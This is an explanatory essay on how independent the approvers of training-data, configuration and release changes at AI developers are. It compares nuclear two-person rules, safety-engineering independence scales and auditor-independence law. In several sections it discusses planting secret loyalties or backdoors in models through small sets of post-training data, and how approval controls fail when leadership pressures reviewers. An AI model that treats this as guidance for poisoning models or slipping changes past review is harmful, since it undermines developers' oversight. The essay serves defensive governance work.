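# Reviewer independence in change approval at AI developers: when approvers share a reporting line with authors or leadership

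## What a second approver is supposed to do

Change approval requires a second party's consent before a change to a system takes effect. AI developers use it for changes to training data, training-run settings and a deployed model's standing instructions, and for decisions to release a model. The person or AI agent who proposes a change is its author, and the person or AI model whose consent is needed is its approver, or reviewer. A two-person rule forbids anyone to carry out a given action alone. Security engineers also call this dual or multi-party authorization, and bankers call it the four-eyes principle.

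The author and approver of a change are often colleagues. They may be on the same team and report to the same manager, who assigns their work, influences their pay, promotion and dismissal, and reports in turn to the chief executive. This chain of managers is a reporting line, and the lowest manager above both people is their shared superior. An approver in that position can be good at catching a colleague's mistakes but poor at stopping a change ordered by someone above them both.

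### How a change reaches a model

A large language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the developer then trains the model on much smaller and more carefully chosen material to shape how it behaves. One common kind of material is the preference example, which consists of a prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the better one. Training on many of these makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. A reward configuration sets how training scores the model's outputs. A system prompt is text that the developer places before each conversation as standing instructions for the model.

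Suppose an engineer submits new preference examples as a proposed edit to a repository, a shared store of files that keeps every earlier version. Automated tests run, and the approver reads the edit, asks questions, and consents or declines. If the approver consents, the edit is merged, which makes it part of the official version. The next training run uses the edit and produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's numerical weights. Staff test the checkpoint, someone approves its release, and the company's servers start running it. A new reward or training configuration goes through the same steps. A system prompt needs no training, so an edit to it can alter a live model almost as soon as it merges. A release decision may involve no edit, in which case the approver judges test results and risks instead.

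In 2024, Google described how it stops people from bypassing these steps for ordinary software. Most source code needs approval from at least one engineer other than the author, and the owners of a system must approve changes to it. An isolated build system turns the code into a runnable program and attaches a signed record of what went into it. When someone tries to run the program under an identity that can reach sensitive data, an automatic system checks the program against a written policy and blocks it if it doesn't comply, even if that person has permission to deploy. Changes to configuration and to the policy itself go through the same review as code.

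Google deliberately allows exceptions to the check. In an emergency, a developer can override it by setting a flag and entering a justification, which engineers call break-glass access. The system then logs the details, with a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google also says that iterative development of machine-learning code does not lend itself to human review before deployment, and it uses alternative controls there, which it does not specify. This second exception is awkward for AI developers because most of their work is iterative machine learning. A company can have very strict controls on its software and looser ones on the data that shapes its models.

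*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, recommends requiring more than one person's authorization to modify a dataset, update the filters that screen training data, or put a model into production. It also recommends independent verification that the model in production matches the approved checkpoint.

### Secret loyalties and small changes

Most bad changes are mistakes, such as mislabelled data or a wrong setting. Approval is a security matter because some are deliberate. The most serious deliberate change is one that gives a model a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed disposition, trained in on purpose, to advance the interests of one actor, such as a government, a company, an executive or a single employee. Users can allow for bias in a model that openly recommends its maker's products, but a model with a secret loyalty appears to serve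 them while it serves someone else.

Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that pursue the actor's goals across many situations without any trigger. They distinguish these from simpler backdoors, in which a model behaves badly only when a particular phrase or circumstance triggers it. They regard backdoors as already feasible. They judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency for sophisticated secret loyalties, but expected that to change in the near future.

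Even a small edit is a concern, partly because the amount of data is a poor guide to its effect. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, so the number needed did not grow in proportion to the size of the model. The backdoors were planted during the first stage of training, in models well below the largest, so the experiment does not establish that a few hundred preference examples could instil a loyalty. It does undercut the assumption that a few hundred examples of any kind must be too small a share of the data to have an effect.

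The other reason is that insiders have access that outsiders lack. Outsiders can slip text into the public web pages used in the first stage of training, but most post-training data comes from private sources, and altering it generally takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less rigorously, because they are alert to poisoned web text and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. The damage is much harder to find after training, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that behavioral tests would uncover even a basic backdoor. Approval is therefore one of the few points at which a person can examine the change itself, as a file with a history and a named author.

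### The two-person rule in nuclear weapons handling

The strict form of the two-person rule comes from the American nuclear arsenal. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a memorandum for the research institute RAND, proposed locks on the weapons and wider use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing in the wrong circumstances. Iklé later recalled, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that until 1957 the weapons had no safety locks and that sometimes a single airman might have had access to a weapon. By his account, the study also recommended that two people always have charge of critical controls, and General Curtis LeMay made sure the Air Force adopted every recommendation.

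The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) states that the rule's purpose was to make it impossible for anyone acting alone to do something wrong or unauthorized to a weapon or critical component. The Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020) states the more modest aim of minimizing and detecting opportunities for such an act.

The rule requires each member of the team to know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorized act promptly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires the same competence for any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Team members must also immediately act to stop a wrong procedure, and must report it. Under U.S. Air Force rules, two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard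 who controls entry to a zone cannot pair up with someone inside it. An unqualified visitor does not count as one of the two and needs a qualified team as escort.

In missile silos, the equipment also enforces the two-person rule. A launch takes two keys, and *Two-man rule*, an entry on the nuclear command website President and the Bomb, notes that the keyholes are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short interval allowed. Like Google, the Air Force makes an exception for emergencies. It permits a departure from the rule when there is an immediate threat to people or to a weapon's security, and requires a report of it. Even in an emergency, the Defense Department's manual prohibits anyone from expending a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

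None of the Air Force's rules against pairing certain people concerns a shared commander. A commander authorizes the team's members, a supervisor verifies that they qualify, and the members report deviations to a supervisor. This arrangement guards against one person who departs from the chain of command's orders, on the assumption that the chain itself is sound. At the top of the chain, no one holds a formal veto over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, as President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains.

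### Three conditions

The military requirements translate fairly directly into conditions that an approver at an AI developer must meet to stop a bad change:

1. The approver can notice the problem.
2. The approver is willing to refuse.
3. The refusal stands.

The change goes through if any one of them fails.

Errors can go unnoticed even when several people are responsible for catching them. Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, recounts how the Air Force mistakenly flew six live hydrogen bombs from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. The storage handlers had an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew did not look through the glass portholes that would have shown whether the warheads were real, nobody at the control center checked the identification numbers that the driver called in, and the navigator did not look at the wing that carried the live missiles. The weapons were missing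 for 36 hours. Anderson attributes these failures to people relying on others and slacking off.

Diligence may not be enough to catch problems in training data either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model inspected a poisoned dataset. Even with exact information about how the attack worked and what behavior it would produce, the model failed to filter out the poisoned samples. An approver could read every line of such a dataset and honestly find nothing wrong, so detecting the poisoning would depend on other evidence, such as where the examples came from, which model generated them, and how a model behaves after training on them.

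Willingness to refuse is a separate matter, because refusing a change can delay work, start an argument with a colleague, and perhaps displease whoever decides on promotions. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on how Google limits access to its systems, warns that multi-party authorization has little value unless someone is able to say no.

A refusal stands if the change stays out until someone has answered the objection. It fails if the author can find a friendlier approver, or if a manager can replace the first one, rewrite the approval policy or take the break-glass route without consequences. One refusal that stood was aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 in October 1962. By Anderson's account, American ships were dropping practice depth charges nearby, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo.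 Firing required the agreement of all three senior officers on board. Vasily Arkhipov, one of the three, refused, and the submarine eventually surfaced and went home.

### Three hundred preference examples

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer proposes 300 new preference examples for post-training, and the approver is a teammate. Both report to the head of post-training, who reports to the chief executive. Each example looks harmless, but together they would tilt the model towards one actor's interests.

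In the first case, the idea is the engineer's own. The teammate may miss the problem or approve the examples out of friendship. But a teammate who objects is in a decent position, because if the engineer complains, the dispute goes to the head of post-training, who has no stake in the examples and good reason to want a saboteur found.

The head of post-training might instead have asked the engineer to put the examples in. The files would be identical and the record would still name the engineer as author, so the teammate might not know whose idea it was. A teammate who does know has a harder job in three ways. The manager's explanation makes odd examples look intended. Refusing the change means refusing the person who writes the teammate's performance review. And if the teammate refuses anyway, the shared superior who would settle the dispute is the person who wanted the change, so the objection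 has to go to someone above that manager or outside the reporting line.

If the chief executive wants the examples included, appealing above the manager no longer helps. The head of post-training is under the same pressure as the teammate, and every appeal within the reporting line ends with the chief executive, who may also have the power to reassign the approver or change the approval rule. Banerjee and Aarne list both executives and junior staff with hands-on access to training among the insiders who might subvert a model.

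Chief executives can legitimately decide what their products should do, and nearly all their requests will be ordinary business, so an order from the top is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. But the rare illegitimate request can come by the same route with a similar explanation, which makes it hard for an approver to recognize.

### Mistakes, lone insiders and leadership

The three versions of the example correspond only loosely to the purposes people have in mind when they require a second approver. Barrett and colleagues list several for Google: approval prevents mistakes, discourages bad actors, and makes attacks harder, since an attacker must compromise a second person or craft a change that survives review. They describe this as protection against "unilateral" insider risk, meaning an insider who acts alone. Restraining the company's own leadership is a separate purpose that is not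 on their list, though people easily read it into a rule designed to prevent mistakes and guard against lone insiders.

When the aim is to catch mistakes, the author and the approver want the same thing. An author who has mislabelled 300 examples would like to know, and will explain the change honestly and hand over the test results. Working closely together helps in this case. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about reviewing emergency access after the fact. They say a teammate has the context to spot even a well-disguised action, but add that a reviewer may also have a close personal relationship with the person under review.

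When a lone insider attempts sabotage, the approver has to detect a purpose that a capable person has hidden, but the organization supports the approver. Management wants the sabotage stopped, and the insider risks dismissal or prosecution. If leadership is behind the sabotage, the approver no longer has that support, and the purpose may be just as well hidden.

A count of the bugs that reviewers catch therefore measures the first condition, with a cooperative author, and provides very little evidence about the other two. A developer could log thousands of approvals in which teammates found real errors and still not know whether any of them would reject a change the chief executive wanted. Planting bad changes under an ordinary engineer's name would give better evidence about lone insiders, but the approvers would believe that management would support a rejection. Evidence about restraining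 leadership has to come from situations in which a superior wanted the change and the approver knew it.

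## Degrees of independence and the odds of stopping a bad change

Safety engineers often have to decide how far a checker should stand from the people who did the work, and several of their standards grade that distance. The clearest scale comes from the car industry. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the management part of a standard that engineers usually call ISO 26262, applies to electrical and electronic systems in vehicles whose malfunction could cause harm. It calls for reviews of the main safety documents, an audit of the development process and an assessment of the safety achieved. Each of these gets one of four levels of independence:

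- I0: a review is advisable, and anyone who does it must be someone other than the author.
- I1: a review is mandatory, and again the reviewer must be someone other than the author.
- I2: the reviewer must come from outside the author's team, which ISO explains as not reporting to the same direct superior.
- I3: the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority.

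I0 and I1 involve the same distance and differ only in whether the review is compulsory. I2 requires the author and approver to have different direct managers, but two engineers under different team leads meet it even if both leads report to the same head of post-training. I2 would therefore protect the approver from a team lead who wanted the 300 preference examples in the training data, but not from a head of post-training who did.

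The required level of independence rises with the danger. ISO grades safety requirements from A, the least demanding, to D. The overall assessment needs I0 at grade B, I2 at C and I3 at D. The hazard analysis, which assigns the grades, and the impact analysis, which determines whether a system counts as new, modified or unchanged, need an I3 review whatever the grade. This is probably because anyone who can lower a hazard's grade can reduce the scrutiny of everything that follows. An AI developer has the same weakness wherever an author can label a change "minor" and so get a lighter approval process.

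Besides independence, ISO gives its assessors the authority to decide how deeply to look, and the company must give them the information, tools and people they need. Engineers who lack the required independence may assist if they did not write the document in question and the assessor checks their input for bias. If the assessor recommends rejection, the company must correct the problems and repeat the assessment. However, the assessor's verdict is only a recommendation, which whoever signs the release weighs with the other evidence.

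### Person, department, organization

ISO 26262 adapts an older standard, IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems across industry and has its own scale of independence. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, applied its 1998 edition to mining machinery. Their "independent person" is separate from the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An "independent department" is separate from the departments that did the work. The highest level of independence, which they call a third party and other versions call an independent organization, requires separate management and other resources. They recommend an independent person for a system whose failure might cause a minor injury. Where failure might threaten life, they recommend a department or a third party and advise against relying on an independent person.

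Sammarco and Fries also list reasons to choose more independence than severity alone would suggest, including complexity, novel technology, and a lack of service history or of experience with similar designs. Nearly all of these apply to post-training a new frontier model.

IEC guidance reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* allows a company to use an internal group as the independent organization if the group has the right skills and its management and resources are separate from those of the main development. This is practical for large manufacturers, but it lets a company reach the highest level of independence while both groups ultimately report to the same chief executive.

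The scale's designers could accept that because of its purpose. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), by a consultant at a testing firm that sells such assessments, describes the aim as stronger protection against self-confirmation bias as the risk grows. ISO similarly wants an unbiased viewpoint and no conflict of interest. Neither aim requires anyone to suspect the head of the company. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), a third edition on which voting closed in November 2026, adds independence requirements for a wider range of checks. But outside hazard analysis, the series still sets no requirements of its own against malicious action.

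IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, splits independence into separate properties instead of ranking it. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) refers to it for definitions, and NASA describes the same three properties in its own program:

- Technical independence means that the reviewers use their own expertise to assess the work, separately from the developer.
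- Managerial independence puts a separate organization in charge of the review. That organization chooses what to examine, how, and on what schedule.
- Financial independence puts the review's budget under an organization other than the developer.

A teammate who knows the subject well and did not write the change has some technical independence but no managerial or financial independence. Management can weaken a review by cutting its budget, without rejecting a finding. According to a report from the National Academies Press, managers facing critical deadlines and tight budgets may cut independent review when they should expand it. NASA funds its reviewers from a central directorate, although individual projects may also pay for services directly.

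### What a "one other engineer" setting provides

Security standards focus on the number of people involved. The catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-53, includes separation of duties and dual authorization. Separation of duties divides powers so that nobody can abuse a privilege without an accomplice. For example, the people who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit records. For dual authorization of a system change, NIST expects both people to be able to judge whether the change is correct. It suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion, and tells organizations to consider the danger of delay when safety requires an immediate response.

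Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an open specification that incorporates key concepts from Google's deployment checks. Its source track grades how well an organization controls changes to its code. At the highest level, two people authorized by the organization must agree to every change to a protected branch (an official line of the code). The author may be one of the two. Neither SLSA nor NIST's dual authorization requires the two people to have different managers.

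Most code repositories have a setting that requires one other engineer to approve each change. This setting can satisfy SLSA's two-party rule and guarantees I1 on ISO's scale. The match with the IEC steps below is approximate.

| Arrangement | ISO level | Nearest IEC 61508 step | Who can still put pressure on the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author approves alone | None | None | There is no approver |
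| One other engineer must approve | I1 | Independent person | The shared manager and everyone above |
| The approver has a different direct superior | I2 | Independent person | The head of the department and everyone above |
| The approver's department has its own management, resources and release authority | I3 | Independent department or organization | The chief executive |
| An outside body with its own funding must approve | I3 | Independent organization | Whoever controls its access to the company |

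### One reviewer, then several

These scales rank arrangements but don't show how much protection each step up adds. Suppose a reviewer notices a particular bad change with probability d and, having noticed it, refuses with probability r. The reviewer then blocks the change with probability b = d × r. If n such reviewers must all consent, and they are statistically independent, so that a lapse by one makes a lapse by another no more likely, the change passes with probability (1 − b)ⁿ.

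Suppose d is 0.6 and r is 0.8, so b is 0.48. The change gets past one reviewer 52% of the time, past two 27% of the time and past three 14% of the time. On these figures, a company worried about bad changes should simply add reviewers.

That conclusion assumes that the reviewers fail independently. Let c be the probability that a single shared cause keeps them all from objecting. The chance that the change passes is then c + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ. The table varies c and keeps d and r as before.

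| Chance of a shared cause | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 52% | 27% | 14% |
| c = 0.05 | 54% | 31% | 18% |
| c = 0.3 | 66% | 49% | 40% |
| c = 0.8 | 90% | 85% | 83% |

When c is 0.3, a bad change has at least a 30% chance of passing, however many reviewers there are. With two reviewers, halving c to 0.15 lowers that chance from 49% to 38%, a slightly larger drop than adding a third reviewer would give. When c is 0.8, adding reviewers has almost no effect.

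The right value of c depends on who wants the change. Nobody pushes for an honest mistake, so the shared causes are things like a misconception common to the whole team, and c may be small. When a shared superior has ordered the change, c could be very high. Overrides also count toward c, because a manager who can set refusals aside can overrule every reviewer at once.

Shared causes can also be technical. Barrett and colleagues note that in large organizations, all the approvers often use the same centrally managed workstations. An attacker who can compromise one workstation may be able to compromise several or all of them, and so supply every approval alone. For very risky operations, they suggest also requiring authorization from a hardened phone, which the attacker would have to compromise separately.

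Reliability engineers use a close relative of this formula, the common-cause or beta-factor model, for equipment with backup parts. The model assigns a fraction of each part's failures, called beta, to causes that disable all the parts together, such as a flood that stops both a pump and its backup. A companion part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) includes a method for estimating the effect of such failures in hardware. Beta differs from c, which is the probability of the shared cause itself. In the example with c at 0.3, a single reviewer fails 66% of the time, and the shared cause accounts for 30 of those 66 percentage points, so beta is about 45%. Engineers typically assume a beta of 10% or less for hardware, but it could easily be higher for reviewers who have the same boss.

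### Hidden changes and divided attention

Even reviewers with no shared boss can fail together, because some changes are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee made this point in 1985 about separately written versions of the same program. Suppose that every reviewer notices the obvious half of all bad changes but has only a 20% chance of noticing each change in the hard half. The average d is still 0.6, and with r at 0.8 one reviewer still lets through 52%. But two reviewers now let through 37% instead of 27%, and three let through 30% instead of 14%. Nearly all the bad changes that get through are from the hard half, and a saboteur would make sure their change was one of those. Reviewers who use different methods, such as one who reads the data and another who tests a model trained on it, may do better than reviewers who all read the same file.

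Adding a reviewer may also make the others less careful. The Air Force staff who loaded live warheads in 2007 each had reason to think that someone else had checked. In the example without a shared cause, two reviewers are worse than one if sharing the job lowers each reviewer's d from 0.6 to below about 0.35.

### When refusing is worth it

The probability r summarizes a decision that an approver makes after noticing a problem. In a simple model, the approver refuses when

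qS + v > P

where q is the chance that the approval later comes to light as a bad one, S is what the approver would then lose, v is the value the approver places on refusing for its own sake, and P is the price of refusing. The product qS is the expected loss from having approved.

Invented numbers, in months of pay, show how the decision can flip. Suppose an approver who consents to a bad change would lose 24 months if exposed, and the chance of exposure is 5%. The expected loss is 1.2 months. If the approver's conscience is worth another month, the total loss from consenting is 2.2. Refusing a teammate may lead to an awkward week and some lost goodwill, equivalent to perhaps one month, so the approver refuses. Refusing the manager who decides on promotions may be equivalent to losing six, so the same approver consents to the same change. If the chance of exposure rose to 25%, the total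 loss from consenting would be 7, and the approver would refuse the manager as well.

A shared superior can affect most of the terms in this inequality. The superior largely sets P, may control the investigations on which q depends, and is unlikely to punish anyone for approving a change that he or she requested. The approver is left with v and outside penalties, such as a court case or a ruined reputation. The superior also shifts the balance for every approver below them, so those approvers tend to give in together, which is one cause of a high c.

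Barrett and colleagues describe this problem in ordinary operations at Google, where an engineer may be uncomfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing at the engineer's desk. They propose letting approvers escalate an approval to a security or investigations team afterwards, or having someone independent audit some or all approvals of a given type. An audit raises q. Escalation is an easier way to object than an open refusal, but it happens after the change has gone through. Escalation therefore works better for a system prompt, which a company can restore in minutes, than for model weights already published for download.

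How well either measure protects against leadership depends on whom the auditors and investigators report to. If they report to the executive who ordered the change, they need as much courage to object as the approver does.

### Collusion and real authority

The economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a similar set of relationships among a principal who owns an enterprise, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent on the principal's behalf. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the agent, which the supervisor can hide but not forge. If hiding it benefits the agent, the agent will offer the supervisor a share of the gain. To prevent this, the principal has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay for silence.

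Colleagues usually exchange favors rather than money. Two engineers who approve each other's changes every day can trade leniency without ever discussing it, and refusing one change may slow down the next ten. Rotating approval duties, as NIST advises, or assigning reviewers at random interrupts these exchanges. Tirole's model also suggests that a company should reward approvers for justified refusals, since an approver measured only on speed has little reason to risk a colleague's goodwill.

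*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a principal who can use an internal auditor, who may collude with the manager being audited, or an external auditor, who will not collude but costs more. The principal can do best by sending the external auditor only some of the time, because the possibility of an external audit helps keep the internal auditor honest. An AI developer that could not afford outside review of every data change might likewise have outsiders re-examine a sample.

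Both models assume that the principal at the top wants the truth. That assumption fails when the order comes from a chief executive who can set the approver's rewards and has something to hide. The remedy then requires someone above the chief executive who can reward honest reports, such as the board, which in listed companies oversees auditors through an audit committee.

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone with the right to decide but little information will often accept the recommendation of someone better informed. A teammate who must approve 300 preference examples in an afternoon has formal authority over them, but the change's author, who knows where they came from and what they do, has most of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole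 also identify a drawback of closer control, which is that a subordinate who expects the superior to interfere has less reason to find good ideas. A company that examines every change thoroughly may therefore get fewer changes worth having.

### The price of distance

An approver from another department usually finds it easier to refuse but knows less about the work, so moving up ISO's scale tends to raise r and lower d. Suppose a teammate notices 60% of bad changes and an outsider notices 40%. Both refuse 95% of the honest mistakes they notice. When they notice a bad change that a manager in the author's department has ordered, the teammate refuses only 20% of the time and the outsider 90%.

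If we ignore any remaining shared cause, two teammates together block 82% of the mistakes but only 23% of the ordered changes. One teammate and one outsider block fewer of the mistakes (73%) but more of the ordered changes (44%). Which pair is better depends on how common each kind of bad change is and how much damage it does. Mistakes are certainly far more frequent, so the case for the outsider rests on changes where a single bad order could do lasting harm.

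ISO's rule on assistants could soften the trade-off by letting an I3 assessor draw on people who know the project well while remaining responsible for the judgment. The insiders contribute to d, while r depends mainly on the assessor. This works only if the insiders volunteer what they know, and they may hold back when their own manager wants the change.

### How many people know

Approvers who consent to a bad change can still disclose it afterwards. If k people know about the change and each independently discloses it with probability l, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − l)ᵏ.

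| Chance that each person discloses | 2 people | 10 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| l = 1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| l = 5% | 10% | 40% | 92% |

These figures are again illustrative, and they are probably too high for a real company. If ten people approve a change, and each has a 60% chance of noticing the problem and a 5% chance of disclosing it if they do, the chance of exposure is 26%, compared with 40% if all ten notice. Shared causes, such as confidentiality agreements, loyalty and a financial stake in the company, can also keep the whole group quiet. A 30% chance of that would reduce the original 40% to 28%.

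Disclosure also affects the earlier decision to approve. As more people learn about a change, q rises and each approver has more reason to refuse. A leader who wants an illegitimate change therefore has a motive to show it to few people. If a sensitive change arrives with an unusually short list of approvers, or with instructions not to discuss it with the usual ones, the approver should find out why before approving it.

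## How finance keeps auditors independent of the people they audit

An external auditor is an accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they follow accounting rules. American law has required listed companies to have one since the 1930s. The company pays the firm, and until 2002 its managers could often choose and replace the firm too. An auditor who challenged the accounts was in much the same position as an approver who refuses a change their own manager wants.

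The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 exposed a weakness in auditor independence. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting, and staff moved between the two companies. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) recount in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that Andersen had an internal group responsible for holding its auditors to professional standards. The group raised problems with the Enron account and made recommendations, but Andersen's top leaders overruled it.

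Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (*107th Congress Public Law 204*). Several of its provisions each remove one way managers can influence an auditor.

### Five levers on an external auditor

The most direct way to keep auditors independent is to take the power to hire, pay and dismiss them away from management. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives that power to the audit committee, a group of directors who may not take consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. The committee appoints the auditor, sets the fee, and settles disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. The company must provide whatever funding the committee considers necessary. If an approver at an AI developer had the same protection, directors would decide the approver's pay and dismissal, and they would settle disputes about preference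 examples instead of the head of post-training.

Managers can also pressure auditors less openly, through the other services they buy from the audit firm. According to Moore and colleagues, by 1999 services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits. A manager could punish a difficult auditor by cancelling a consulting contract while keeping the audit contract. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars audit firms from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, financial system design, valuations, internal auditing and several other services. Section 202 requires the audit committee to approve the remaining services in advance. Moore and colleagues object that the ban leaves out tax services and that the regulator can grant exemptions case by case.

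Section 203 limits long relationships by requiring the partner who leads an audit, and the partner who reviews it, to leave that client after five years. The firm itself can stay indefinitely, so the new partner inherits the old one's colleagues, files and past judgments. The European Union went further in 2014 by adopting a rule that most listed companies must change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions.

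An auditor may also go easy on a client in the hope of a job there. Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked on its audit for that firm during the year before the current audit began. A client that hires its auditor straight into one of these posts therefore has to change audit firms, but the rule doesn't cover more junior jobs.

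Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it unlawful for officers and directors, or anyone acting under their direction, to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the financial statements materially misleading. The Act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect audit firms and punish them.

These specific rules rest on a general test from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. An auditor fails the test if "a reasonable investor, with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances," would conclude that the auditor cannot judge objectively and impartially. Nobody has to prove that the auditor was biased, which is sensible because bias in a particular judgment is very hard to prove. For the 300 preference examples, the question would be whether an informed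 outsider would trust a teammate to judge them. Moore and colleagues see a danger in tests of this kind because the profession has tended to respond to scandals with changes that make auditors look more independent without making them so.

### Five threats to an approver's judgment

The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants, on which many countries base their own rules, sorts the dangers by how they affect a person's judgment. It names five threats, and all of them can arise when one engineer approves another's preference examples:

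- **Self-interest:** the person stands to gain or lose from the outcome. The approver might own company shares that will be worth more if the model ships on time, or have a change of their own waiting for the author's approval.
- **Self-review:** the person has to judge their own earlier work. The approver might have written the script that generated the examples, or have passed a similar batch last month.
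- **Advocacy:** the person has promoted the position under review. The approver might have argued in planning meetings for the behavior that the examples would teach.
- **Familiarity:** a long or close relationship makes the person too sympathetic or too trusting. The approver might have worked beside the author for three years and skim the file because the author's work is usually good.
- **Intimidation:** actual or perceived pressure deters the person from acting objectively. The head of post-training might ask why the approval is taking so long, or the author might mention that the chief executive is waiting for it.

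Giving the author and approver different managers mainly reduces intimidation and some kinds of self-interest. It doesn't remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares, and an approver from another department may still have written the script or argued for the behavior.

Under their professional code, accountants must remove the circumstances that create a threat, use safeguards to reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline the work. People who approve code and data changes seldom have a recognized way to decline. An approver who feels compromised can leave the request for someone else, but there is then no record of the reason, and the author can look for a friendlier colleague.

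### Bias that the auditor does not notice

Moore and colleagues argue that most compromised auditors sincerely believe they are objective, and that deliberate corruption is the exception. They call their theory moral seduction and base it on a review of other people's research. On their account, auditors seldom see a problem and then weigh the consequences of objecting, as the simple model of refusal in the previous section assumed approvers do.

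They cite research in which people with a stake in a conclusion focused on the evidence for it and examined contrary evidence more harshly. Professional auditors were vulnerable to the same biases as laypeople. Diekmann and colleagues found in 1997 that people were more cautious about indulging a bias when they made their own proposal than when they only accepted or rejected someone else's. An auditor who signs off on accounts that management has prepared is accepting or rejecting someone else's work, and so is an approver who reviews a finished edit.

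Moore and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of how a good auditor could end up in a cover-up over four years. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, both are hiding what they did. Approvals of post-training data could follow a similar sequence, with each batch only slightly more biased than the last one the same person approved.

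In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) present experimental evidence of unconscious bias. They compared participants' public statements with their private judgments of what was true. Affiliation with an interested party shifted both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The match between the two suggests that participants believed what they were saying.

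In the earlier model, unconscious bias lowers d, the chance of noticing a bad change, but does not affect r, the chance of refusing one. Bonuses for refusing and penalties for approving therefore do little, because the approver sees no reason to refuse and no risk in approving. The remedy has to change who reviews the changes or how they review them.

Having to answer to someone does not reliably reduce bias either. Moore and colleagues write that people who must justify themselves to a powerful audience with known views tend to drift towards those views, often without realizing it. People reason more self-critically when they respect the audience's expertise and cannot easily guess its opinion. An approver who has to explain decisions to the head of post-training usually knows which answer that person would like. Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire, because advisers may feel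 freer to give biased advice once they have warned the recipient.

The evidence about actual audits is weaker. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that studies disagree on whether high consulting fees bias auditors, that research on mandatory rotation is mixed, and that their evidence that the client's power to hire and fire harms audit quality is only indirect. Nelson, a critic, argued that the profession deserved trust and that researchers should collect more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. A later field experiment in Gujarat, India, in which factories neither chose nor directly paid their pollution auditors, gives more direct support for changing who appoints auditors.

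The case for the Sarbanes-Oxley rules rests more on psychology experiments and major failures than on measured improvements from each rule. The experiments are good evidence that affiliation distorts judgment, but they don't show how much of the distortion a five-year rotation or a one-year hiring ban removes.

### Internal auditors, who stay on the payroll

Internal auditors are a closer match for approvers at AI developers, because they work for the organization whose operations and controls they examine. Their head, the chief audit executive, is usually a senior employee. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *About the profession frequently asked questions* recommends reporting to both management and the organization's most senior oversight group. The chief audit executive typically answers to the board for the substance of the work and to the chief executive for everyday administration.

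The institute's Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, require the board to have a direct reporting relationship with the chief audit executive, authorize that person's appointment and removal, and have a say in their performance evaluation and pay. The board and the executive can discuss sensitive matters without senior management present. At least once a year, the executive must confirm to the board that the internal audit function is independent. Under the standards, an auditor's objectivity is also presumed to be impaired when they examine an activity they were responsible for within the past 12 months.

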